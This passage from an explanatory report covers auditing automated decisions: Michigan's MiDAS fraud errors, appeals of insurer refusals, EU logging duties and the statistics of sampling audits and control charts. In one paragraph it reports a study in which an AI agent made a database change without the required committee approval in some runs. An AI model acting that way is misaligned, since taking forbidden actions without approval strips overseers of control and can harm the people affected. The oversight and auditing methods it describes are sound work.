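The final figure of 85% is the better estimate for all fully automated findings, although the agency's categories seem to have changed between counts. In May 2017 it reported about 50,000 cases, some 28,000 of which had involved staff. By August the total was 62,784, of which 22,589 had gone to an investigator. Elsewhere the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of findings might have come from what the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit called "auto-adjudication". Without a reliable count of the decisions its software made, an agency will struggle to work out how many were wrong.

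Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency reported that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, and a few of those people may well have committed fraud. But the agency had accused them all without the evidence its own law required, so the accusations were errors even where the overpayments were real.

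The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes most of 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement to a few causes. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of them. In another 15%, a reviewer contacted the claimant and got new information, and in 7.5% the deciding information had reached the agency after the original decision. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained also point to a data import fault, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, so the software often made accusations without all the information it needed. Staff involvement reduced the error rate but left it very high, probably in part because staff could use the same decision trees as the software.

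Appeals had revealed little of this. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period were resolved on appeal, while 62,784 were never appealed. About 44,000 of the unappealed cases turned out to be wrong. The appeal rate of roughly 7% could have reassured anyone who didn't know how few people had received a readable notice.

Other warning signs appeared earlier. The number of appeals waiting for a judge began rising in June 2013, before MiDAS launched, and peaked above 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit that FOX 17 (2016) reported. The Associated Press reports that judges affirmed just 8% of the computer's fraud findings that reached them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. A finance department could easily have taken that growth as success against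 fraud.

Some of the warnings came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The court could not tell which director had received his advice. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, got updates on the project every week or two but said she had been unaware of any "issues". She ordered the shutdown after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

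Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. A state court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The unemployment agency's supervisors won the federal case in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law (Justia's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). The threat of a lawsuit is therefore an unreliable incentive for managers to look for silent errors.

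### Appeals against health insurance refusals

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called *prior authorisation*. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public programme for older people, handled nearly 53 million requests and refused 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

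Of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal, and insurers overturned 93 of those and upheld 22. This overturn rate of about four in five does not necessarily hold for all refusals, because nobody reviewed the other 885. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.8%, if all were wrong. Even this range assumes that the insurers decided every appeal correctly.

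The true error rate among all refusals is probably well below 80%, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. They may also add documents that the insurer hadn't seen. A refusal overturned because of new documents still counts as an error here, since our definition assumes the full facts, but the remedy may be a better request form rather than a better model. On the other hand, some patients with strong cases are too ill or discouraged to appeal. KFF reports that the share of refusals appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, so the mix of appealed cases may have changed too.

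Appeals reveal even less in insurance that people buy for themselves through the public Marketplaces. HealthCare.gov plans refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, according to On the Margins' *KFF finds 19% in-network denial rate in 2024 HealthCare.gov plans* (2026). According to KFF figures quoted by Likelier, a statistics website, patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million refusals, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that were appealed. Appeals therefore overturned about one refusal in a thousand.

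A 2024 federal rule requires many insurers to publish how often they approve and deny prior authorisation requests, and the figures for 2025 went online on 31 March 2026, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short*. MedCity News' *KFF* (2026) reports that KFF examined 14 insurers with about 71 million members. The results in the table are from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*.

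| Type of insurance | Standard requests refused, 2025 | Refusals overturned among those appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 12% refusal rate for Medicare Advantage can't be compared directly with the 7.7% from a year earlier, because the two analyses use different data and the newer rate covers only standard requests. Medicaid's overturn rate may be lower because its patients appeal weaker cases or its insurers are stricter on appeal, so the lower rate doesn't show that its refusals are sounder. The published totals don't show which services insurers refused, and the rule doesn't require insurers to separate refusals in which AI played a part.

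That gap matters more now that Medicare itself uses AI for prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required approval for only a few services. Becker's *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* notes that it began a prior authorisation pilot in 2026. The pilot, called WISeR, covers selected services in six states. Technology companies use AI to help screen the requests, and Medicare pays them a share of the spending they avert. A licensed clinician must make any refusal, but the companies still earn more when they refuse more, and wrong refusals are the errors least likely to be discovered. An audit of a random sample of refusals, by reviewers with no share in the savings, would be a much better check than the appeal rate.

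### Designs that produce a signal

An organisation can make errors easier to notice before it hires more reviewers. The most basic step is to keep a record of every decision. The record should contain the input data as they stood at the time, the rule, the versions of the model and its instructions, the output and the reason for it, and who or what carried out each step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this "decision–action lineage" and extends it to the action's effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

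Supervisors need to save a model's outputs as well as its inputs, because rerunning the model later may give different results. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament by topic five times with identical settings. About 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once. The study also shows why model versions matter. Yorke called the model by a general name, which the supplier can point to a newer version, and ran the repeats five months after the main experiment. Comparing the repeats with the main experiment therefore can't separate the effect of different settings from that of changes over time.

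In the Michigan lawsuit, a good record contradicted an agency witness who said that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. The log marked each of the final stages "batch", meaning it was automatic, and the stages had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The main limitation of records is that they help only if someone reads them. They are cheap to store, but they are full of personal data, so the organisation has to protect them and eventually delete them. A reviewer also can't tell from a record that an employer reported the wrong wage, and the reason a language model writes for its decision may not be what produced it.

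*Notices* let the people affected do some of the checking, and they often know facts that no reviewer has. A useful notice states the decision, the facts and rule behind it, whether software made it, how to contest it and by when, and what will happen if the person doesn't reply. After a lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to keep revising its forms. The sender should also count returned letters and unopened messages. Telephoning 50 people a month to ask whether they know they were refused would cost little and would have exposed Michigan's problem within weeks. Better notices lead to more appeals, which take staff time and reveal few errors that favoured the recipient.

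*Tracking appeals by cause* is much more useful than counting them. When a claimant wins, the clerk records what went wrong, such as a false entry, a misread rule or a missing document, and then searches for other cases with the same feature, including those nobody appealed. In Michigan, one successful appeal about averaged wages could have led the agency to thousands of other people. Classifying an appeal may take ten minutes, and the search takes longer. Withdrawn and dismissed appeals need a recorded cause too, because otherwise an organisation that gives in before the hearing will have no record of the error. This method can't find a fault that affects only people who never appeal.

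*Later outcomes* can reveal errors that neither the organisation nor the person affected noticed at the time. A lender can compare predicted with actual repayment, and an insurer can check whether patients it refused soon needed emergency care. These checks may take months or years and often require data from another organisation. The results are also hard to interpret because the decision may have affected the outcome. A patient who recovers without the treatment may have been lucky, and one who gets worse might have done so even with it. For lenders, the selective labels problem remains, since rejected applicants have no repayments to compare.

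The direct remedy is to decide a small random share of cases the other way. Suppose the lender with 3,000 rejections approves 60 of them at random, for loans of $5,000 each. If a fifth default and repay nothing, it loses $60,000, less any interest the others pay, but it learns how rejected applicants repay, which it could not have learned from its own records. It can limit the loss by choosing only applicants just below the cut-off, though it then learns nothing about those further below.

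Such trials are ethical only where the person gains or loses little from the change. Nobody should randomly refuse benefits to an eligible family or release defendants at random. A benefits agency may also be forbidden to pay ineligible people at random. In those cases, the organisation can send a random sample of decisions to reviewers who decide without seeing the system's answer. This takes reviewers' time and measures disagreement with the reviewers, who also make mistakes. Repeating the decision with other versions of the software is a weaker substitute. When Yorke compared eight configurations of the same model, there were 191 questions on which all eight agreed with one another but not with the human coders.

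*Alerts* are meant to bring a change to someone's attention quickly, such as refusals doubling overnight, replies to a questionnaire stopping, or penalty income rising tenfold. The alert should go to a named person with the authority to stop the system, and to a second person if the first doesn't answer within a set time. A shared mailbox is not enough, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012, when nobody acted on its system's warning emails. Alerts also have to be few. If a company watches 200 measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff will get two false alarms a day on average and soon stop looking.

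Alerts triggered by change also miss faults present from the start. MiDAS was unreliable from its first day, so its own history would have been a misleading baseline. A new system therefore needs an outside comparison, such as the rate at which staff found fraud before the system was in use.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose information about their automated moderation. A platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation in the decision and explains how to contest the decision. Users must be able to complain to the platform, which can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Platforms other than small ones must also publish moderation reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools.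 The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language and report twice a year. Common templates apply to data from July 2025 onward, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026.

The Act doesn't prescribe how to calculate the error rate, and the choice of method can affect the reported rate more than the quality of the tool does. A platform that counts successful complaints as errors will report a low rate if few users complain. One that rechecks a random sample of removals will usually find more errors. Neither method counts harmful posts that the software left online. To find those, a platform would have to sample content it had not removed.

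Yorke shows how much the choice of cases can inflate a system's measured accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with the human coders on 69.6% of the parliamentary questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, accuracy rose to 79.0%, though no answers had changed. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services and found that they set expectations for testing and oversight, but not consistently for reporting shared errors, changing answers or selective evaluation. Readers of any published error rate should therefore ask which decisions it covers and how the organisation established the right answers.

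The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit, public benefits and hiring, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

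These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations should check which date now applies, but they have good reason to start logging earlier, because nobody can reconstruct a missing record afterwards.

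Six months is also too short for many decisions. Michigan opened its fraud case against Cahoo in May 2014, found against her in May 2015 and was still pursuing the debt in January 2017. An organisation should keep the record of a decision for at least as long as the person can contest it or is still affected by it.

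## Estimating the error rate from samples

A manager can estimate what share of all decisions are wrong from a random sample, but not from complaints, appeals and alerts, because the auditor picks the sample without regard to whether anyone objected. The auditor defines which decisions to cover and what counts as an error, draws cases at random, has people review them, settles their disagreements, calculates the error rate and acts on it. Statisticians worked out most of the mathematics long ago for factories and clinical trials. The steps before the calculation need at least as much care, because no formula can correct for a badly drawn or badly judged sample.

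### Defining the population and the error

The *population* is the full set of decisions the estimate is about, such as every claim an insurer's system refused in March. The auditor needs a complete list of these decisions. Claims that people withdrew, or that the system closed without sending a letter, are often stored in a different part of the database, and they may be the worst handled.

An AI agent's results on the same task can vary between runs, so the population has to consist of runs rather than tasks. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 office tasks, repeated each task at least eight times per model, and compared the database before and after each run. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. No model caused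 damage on every run of any task. In the development tests, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but on average a single run of one of these would have shown no damage 80% of the time, so trying each task once before release gives only weak evidence of safety.

The auditor writes down what counts as an error before anyone opens a file, and sorts errors by severity. A benefit that is $3 too low and a wrongly refused operation are both errors, but a single rate that combines them is of little use.

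The organisation should decide in advance how many errors it will tolerate, as the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects. Under its *Human review* guidance, organisations should document their sampling method and sample size, the target accuracy, the acceptable tolerance and the checks that keep errors within it. They should also log every reviewer override with the reason, and report test results to senior management. The guidance suggests manual review as an option when automated decisions fall below the acceptable level.

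The guidance leaves the numbers to the organisation, so in principle a company could document a sample of 50 and a tolerance of 10%. After auditing AI recruitment tools, the regulator noted that accuracy should generally be "better than random", according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* (2024). That is a very low standard for a system that screens job applicants.

### Drawing and reviewing the cases

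A random number generator should pick the cases, and someone outside the team that runs the system should keep the list. Reviewers must not replace a case because its file is missing or too complicated. Suppose they find 12 errors in a sample of 2,400, a rate of 0.5%, but have replaced 60 such cases. If a third of those 60 were wrong, the original sample contained about 32 errors, a rate of about 1.3%.

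Where possible, reviewers should decide each case from the facts before they see the system's answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos while they could see an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the planted errors when the AI's rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more often than when the AI was right (17%). Blind review takes longer, however, and an auditor can't always hide the answer. If an agent has already run a command, the reviewer can at least read the request first and write down what the agent should have done.

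The radiology results showed why some cases need a second reviewer who works separately. *PremiseCheck* (2026) used this kind of double review to classify 178 comments from scientific peer reviews, all judged incorrect by experts, according to the kind of mistake. The two researchers did not see the label an AI model had given, worked through the comments in different random orders, and were not to discuss any until both had finished. They still disagreed on 38 comments (21%), and in 21 of those, at least one had chosen "unclear". Such cases are worth collecting because they often show that the rule itself is vague. A third, more senior reviewer can settle the disagreements, but the auditor should keep the original answers and report how often reviewers differed.

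When errors are rare, false accusations distort the estimate more than missed errors do. Let *f* be the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly mark as errors, and *d* the detection rate, as before. The rate they report is then

reported rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With *p* at 0.5%, *d* at 80% and *f* at just 1%, the reported rate is 1.4%, almost three times the true one. Rearranging gives *p* = (reported rate − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction when an AI model supplies the labels. It works only if the organisation knows *d* and *f* fairly well. A simpler option is to review every reported error a second time. In a sample of 2,400 that means about 33 extra reviews, which should remove most of the 24 false alarms.

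Two independent reviews of the same cases give a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss, which rechecking only the flagged errors can't provide. If one reviewer finds 10 errors, the other finds 9, and 8 are on both lists, then the second reviewer caught 8 of the first one's 10. That suggests the second reviewer detects 80% of errors, so the total is about 9/0.8, or 11. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, as they probably do.

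### Calculating the rate

If reviewers find *x* errors in *n* randomly drawn cases, the estimated error rate is *x*/*n*. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To get a margin of *e* on either side, the auditor therefore needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*².

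For an error rate of 0.5% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995/0.001², or about 19,100 cases. The table also shows how long the twenty reviewers from the earlier example would need, at 2,400 cases a day.

| Margin (percentage points) | Cases | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 2,100 | 1 |
| ±0.2 | 4,800 | 2 |
| ±0.1 | 19,100 | 8 |
| ±0.05 | 76,400 | 32 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The auditor has to guess *p* beforehand, from an earlier audit or a small trial. If the true rate turns out to be 1%, a sample of 19,100 gives a margin of 0.14 points instead of 0.1.

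The formula is unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors. For 12 errors in 2,400 cases, it gives a range of 0.22% to 0.78%, while an exact calculation gives 0.26% to 0.87%. Software can easily do the exact calculation, so there is little reason to use the formula except for planning.

If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The auditor can instead ask how high *p* could be before a clean sample would be surprising. The chance that *n* cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the *rule of three*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 300 cases show no error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 clean cases. For very small samples the auditor needs an exact interval, which will be wide. After eight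 clean runs of an agent's task, the exact 95% interval of the kind Khurdi uses extends to a failure rate of 37%.

A related calculation gives the chance of noticing a fault. If a fault affects a share *s* of decisions, a sample of *n* decisions will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 0.1% of decisions, or 50 a day in the earlier example, this probability is about 91% in a sample of 2,400 and about 26% in a sample of 300. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the errors they see, the chances of noticing the fault fall to about 85% and 21%.

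*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies this arithmetic to a proposed audit, in which auditors question staff at AI companies about research that AI largely carried out, to see whether any person understands it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. For a fault that affects one decision in a thousand, the same formula gives a sample of about 4,600 decisions.

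### Sampling more of the cases that matter

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the population into groups (strata), samples each separately and weights the results by group size. The auditor can then review more of the rare, high-stakes cases without distorting the overall estimate. Suppose an insurer refused 100,000 claims in a month, including 2,000 for major operations, and can review 2,400 of them. A simple random sample would include only about 48 refused operations, so the insurer instead samples 800 refusals from that group and 1,600 from the rest.

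| Refusals | Number | Reviewed | Errors found | Refusals each reviewed case represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2,000 | 800 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Other claims | 98,000 | 1,600 | 8 | 61.25 | 490 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,400 | 48 | | 590 |

Dividing 48 errors by 2,400 reviews would give an error rate of 2%. That is far too high because operations make up a third of the sample but only 2% of the refusals. The weighted estimate is 590 errors, or 0.59%. It is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples it would average to the true number.

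The extra reviews of operations widen the overall estimate's margin slightly, to about ±340 errors, compared with ±300 if the insurer had sampled both groups in proportion to their size. But they shrink the margin for operations from about ±120 errors to ±23. They are worthwhile if a wrongly refused operation costs the patient $40,000 and any other mistake $300, because the 100 errors in operations then do $4 million of harm and the other 490 do less than $150,000.

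The standard rule for dividing up the reviews, *Neyman allocation*, assigns them in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts the rule to testing AI models. For the insurer, the rule would assign only about 140 reviews to operations, because it is designed to give the best estimate of the *number* of errors. If the insurer weights each error by its cost, the rule assigns reviews to all 2,000 operations.

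Dividing reviews equally among groups can give a less accurate estimate than a plain random sample. Choi and colleagues estimated the share of 8,000 test questions that a model had answered correctly, using 200 checked answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each group and 2.5 with numbers proportional to group size. It would have been about 2.8 with a plain random sample of 200. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so equal division put too many reviews in the small ones. Even the best possible allocation reduced the error by less than 0.1 points compared with the proportional one, so an auditor who doesn't know where errors are concentrated should start with proportional numbers.

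Another approach, *importance sampling*, makes decisions more likely to be selected when the system's confidence in them is low. The auditor weights each error by the inverse of its decision's chance of selection. If a low-confidence decision was four times as likely to enter the sample as an average one, an error in it counts as a quarter of an error. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined this with stratification at Amazon. One test used 342,035 decisions from a deployed system that was wrong 0.44% of the time, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two errors. The mean squared error of the combined method's estimate was about a sixth of that from random sampling with 500 reviews, and between a fifth and a quarter with 2,500.

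If gains like that held elsewhere, the number of reviews needed could fall from 19,100 to around 4,000. But the gains depend on how well the scores predict mistakes. On a small set of breast cancer cases, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random selection because the model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. A confident mistake has a low chance of selection and a large weight, so selecting just one can make the estimate jump.

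Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, update each case's chance of being selected for human review as reviews come in. AI models give a provisional answer for every case, and people check more of the cases where human answers have been hard to predict. On a set of human votes between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best rival method needed 1,100. An interval that wide is useless for a rate near 0.5%, though it is useful for one near 50%. In simulations, choosing cases on which the AI models disagreed did much worse than choosing at random.

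### Releasing or holding a batch

Factories use *acceptance sampling* to decide whether to ship a batch of goods, known as a lot. In the simplest plan, an inspector draws *n* items at random and rejects the lot if more than *c* are defective, according to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* The same method works for decisions that an organisation can hold back for a few hours, such as a night's run of benefit renewals, but not for decisions that take effect immediately, such as an agent's commands.

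To choose *n* and *c*, the organisation first chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one. It then decides how often it is willing to hold a good batch and to pass a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary risks as 5% for holding a good batch and 10% for passing a bad one. If an error rate of 0.5% is acceptable and 1.5% is not, the organisation can meet these limits almost exactly by reviewing 800 decisions and holding the batch if more than 7 are wrong.

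A plan's *operating characteristic curve* shows the chance of passing a batch at each true error rate. The table gives points on the curves of three plans, assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| True error rate | 800 reviewed, up to 7 errors allowed | 300 reviewed, none allowed | 100 reviewed, up to 1 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 99.9% | 47% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 22% | 91% |
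| 1% | 45% | 5% | 74% |
| 1.5% | 9% | 1% | 56% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 40% |

The second plan is mostly a nuisance because it holds 78% of acceptable batches. The third requires little checking but passes 40% of batches with a 2% error rate, which means 1,000 wrong decisions in a batch of 50,000. An organisation that has to document a sample size and a tolerance, as the ICO expects, could publish a table like this for its chosen plan. Outsiders would learn far more from it than from the sample size alone.

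NIST also describes double sampling, in which reviewers take a second sample if the first is borderline, before deciding whether to accept the batch. This requires fewer reviews when a batch is clearly good or bad, but makes the workload harder to predict.

Factory staff often inspect every item in a rejected lot and replace the bad ones. NIST's formula for the error rate that remains after this is *P*ₐ*p*(*N* − *n*)/*N*, where *P*ₐ is the chance that a lot passes and *N* is its size. With the first plan, batches of 50,000 and a true error rate of 1%, the long-run error rate is about 0.45%. But staff would have to read 27,700 decisions per batch on average, and the twenty reviewers can read 2,400 a day. An organisation with that much AI output will usually have to find the cause of the errors and run the held decisions again instead. Meanwhile everyone in the batch waits, including the 99%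 whose decisions were right, and the delay may do real harm if the decisions are about rent or food.

### Checking the rate every day

A *control chart* plots the error rate of each day's sample between two limits and signals a problem when a point falls outside them. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits as

*p* ± 3√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*],

where *p* is the long-run error rate. With *p* at 0.5% and daily samples of 2,400, the limits are 0.07% and 0.93%. The chart therefore signals on a day with 23 or more errors, or with 1 or none. The low signal matters too, because a day with almost no errors is more likely to mean careless reviewers or a broken sample than a sudden improvement.

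If the error rate stays at 0.5%, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 330 days. If the rate doubles to 1%, the chart has a 61% chance of signalling each day, so it will usually signal within two days. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 0.5% to 0.6% means 50 more wrong decisions every day, but the chart would take about 45 days on average to signal it. The limits assume that errors are independent. If they are correlated, the organisation should base its limits on the variation it has observed.

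A manager who pools all the cases reviewed so far and tests every morning whether the error rate exceeds the target will get too many false alarms from an ordinary statistical test. A test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm if the manager runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first alarm raises the overall risk, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall risk for trials of two equally good treatments, and the pattern is broadly the same for other data.

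| Number of looks | Risk of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Each look includes most of the data from the one before, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with separate samples, where 20 tests would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. But with unlimited looks, a false alarm is still certain.

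Statisticians have built tests that avoid this. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought them to website experiments, whose owners also like to watch results come in. A simple version works like a series of bets. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 0.5% and the auditor suspects 1%. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes all of it on each reviewed case. An error multiplies the money by 0.01/0.005, or 2. A correct decision multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the average multiplier is

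0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995) = 1,

so the game is fair. In a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every case, raise an alarm at $20, and still have at most a 5% risk of a false one. If the true error rate is 1%, the money typically reaches $20 after roughly 1,500 cases, which is less than one day's sample.

Simulations support the theory. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applied an ordinary test and one of the newer kind to simulated survey data, checking the results after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test gave far too many false alarms, while the newer test's false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

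An interval that stays valid whenever it is checked is wider than a conventional interval, which is calculated once at the end. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues with a budget of about 2,000 human labels, the final widths were 5.4 and 3.4 percentage points respectively. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, making the always-valid interval as narrow as the conventional one would take about two and a half times as many reviews. The conventional interval is the better choice for an organisation that publishes one error rate a year.

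Neither kind of test helps much until the right answers are known, and a lender, for example, may wait a year to see who repays. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) suggests the newer methods for systems whose answers arrive late, but notes that nobody had yet used them to judge whether the evidence about a system is enough.

### The dispute over small samples

The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share of decisions it covers. This is the usual reply to critics of sampling, who doubt that anyone can vouch for 50,000 decisions after reading 2,400 of them. To adjust for the size of the population, a statistician multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of decisions sampled and *N* is the total. With an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 2,400 has a margin of ±0.28 percentage points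 whether it comes from 50,000 decisions or from 50 million. A rule such as "review 5% of cases" is therefore a poor one, because it would require 2.5 million reviews from the larger system and only 20 from an office that makes 400 decisions.

The reply is correct about the error rate if the sample was random. Choi and colleagues show why this condition matters. If reviewers find 12 errors in 2,400 cases, those results alone allow any total from 12 errors to 47,612, because the unread decisions could all be right or all be wrong. Only random sampling makes the extreme totals very improbable. If the auditor chose cases for convenience, the sample can't rule out any total in that range.

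The critics are right about rare, severe errors, because even a precise estimate of the overall error rate doesn't protect against them. Suppose one decision a day does irreparable harm. If the organisation reviews a random 4.8% of decisions and reviewers recognise 80% of such errors, it will take 26 days on average to find the first, and about 26 will have occurred by then.

A high error rate in a small group can go unnoticed in the same way. If 100 of the 50,000 daily applicants write in Somali and the system decides a fifth of their cases wrongly, that adds 0.04 percentage points to the overall error rate, far less than the daily sample can detect. Each day's sample will contain about five of these applicants and one of the errors. After 20 days, the combined sample will contain about 96 of them and 19 errors. The pattern is then easy to see, but only if reviewers record the language and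 somebody breaks down the results by it. *TS-Neyman* (2026) recommends setting a minimum number of reviews for each group and deciding in advance which groups to report on. Reviewing 30 cases a day from this group would reveal about six errors on the first day.

Minimum numbers help only with groups that somebody has thought of. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor can move from one suspected weak spot to another and stop at any time. It uses the betting method to limit the risk of a false alarm, and in some of the paper's tests about 20 cases were enough for a firm conclusion. Such a search can show that a system fails some group badly, but it can't give the average error rate because the auditor deliberately looks for trouble. A system may also pass only because the auditor searched poorly.

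Random sampling also does little for the people whose cases stay unread. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows that if the overall error rate is *p*, and reviewers read a share *b* of all cases containing a share *R* of all errors, the error rate among the unread cases is exactly *p*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*). In a random sample, *R* is about equal to *b*, so the rate among unread cases remains about *p*. Targeted review can lower this rate substantially. In an audit of automated hiring decisions, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that the 5% of decisions with the strongest signs of bias included 55% of the harmed candidates, while a random 5% included 6%. If the overall error rate were 0.5%, equally effective targeting would leave an error rate of 0.24% among the unread decisions.

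An organisation can divide its reviewers' time between the two uses. If the twenty reviewers spend 400 of their 2,400 daily reviews on a random sample, they will take about ten working weeks to read the 19,100 cases needed for a precise estimate of the error rate. They can spend the other 2,000 on decisions that look doubtful, as long as the auditor leaves those results out of the estimate or weights them to account for their chance of selection.

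## Choosing what people review and keeping their review effective

After reviewing the random sample, the twenty reviewers have 6,000 minutes a day left for prior review, enough for 2,000 more cases. The manager has to choose which of the 50,000 daily decisions to send them. The manager also has to keep them attentive, because choosing the right case doesn't help if the reviewer approves it without noticing the error.

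### Ranking cases by the harm a review prevents

A prior review prevents harm if the decision is wrong, the reviewer notices, and nobody would otherwise have put it right in time. The expected harm prevented by reviewing one case is

*p* × *H* × *d* × *u*,

where *p* is the error rate for that kind of case, *H* the average harm an error does, *d* the detection rate and *u* the share of the harm that would remain without prior review. Dividing by *L*, the minutes a review takes, gives the harm prevented per minute. The manager can rank every kind of case by that figure.

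The term *u* accounts for reversibility. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody notices an error later, and correcting it then undoes 60% of the harm. Later correction removes 30% of the harm on average, so *u* is 0.7. If an error is likely to go unnoticed, *u* is close to 1 even when the decision would be easy to reverse.

The table applies this to three kinds of decisions that a health insurer's system might make. The numbers are invented.

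| | Refused operation | Payment to a newly changed bank account | Hospital bill paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 200 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Error rate, *p* | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Harm per error, *H* | $20,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Detection rate, *d* | 60% | 90% | 80% |
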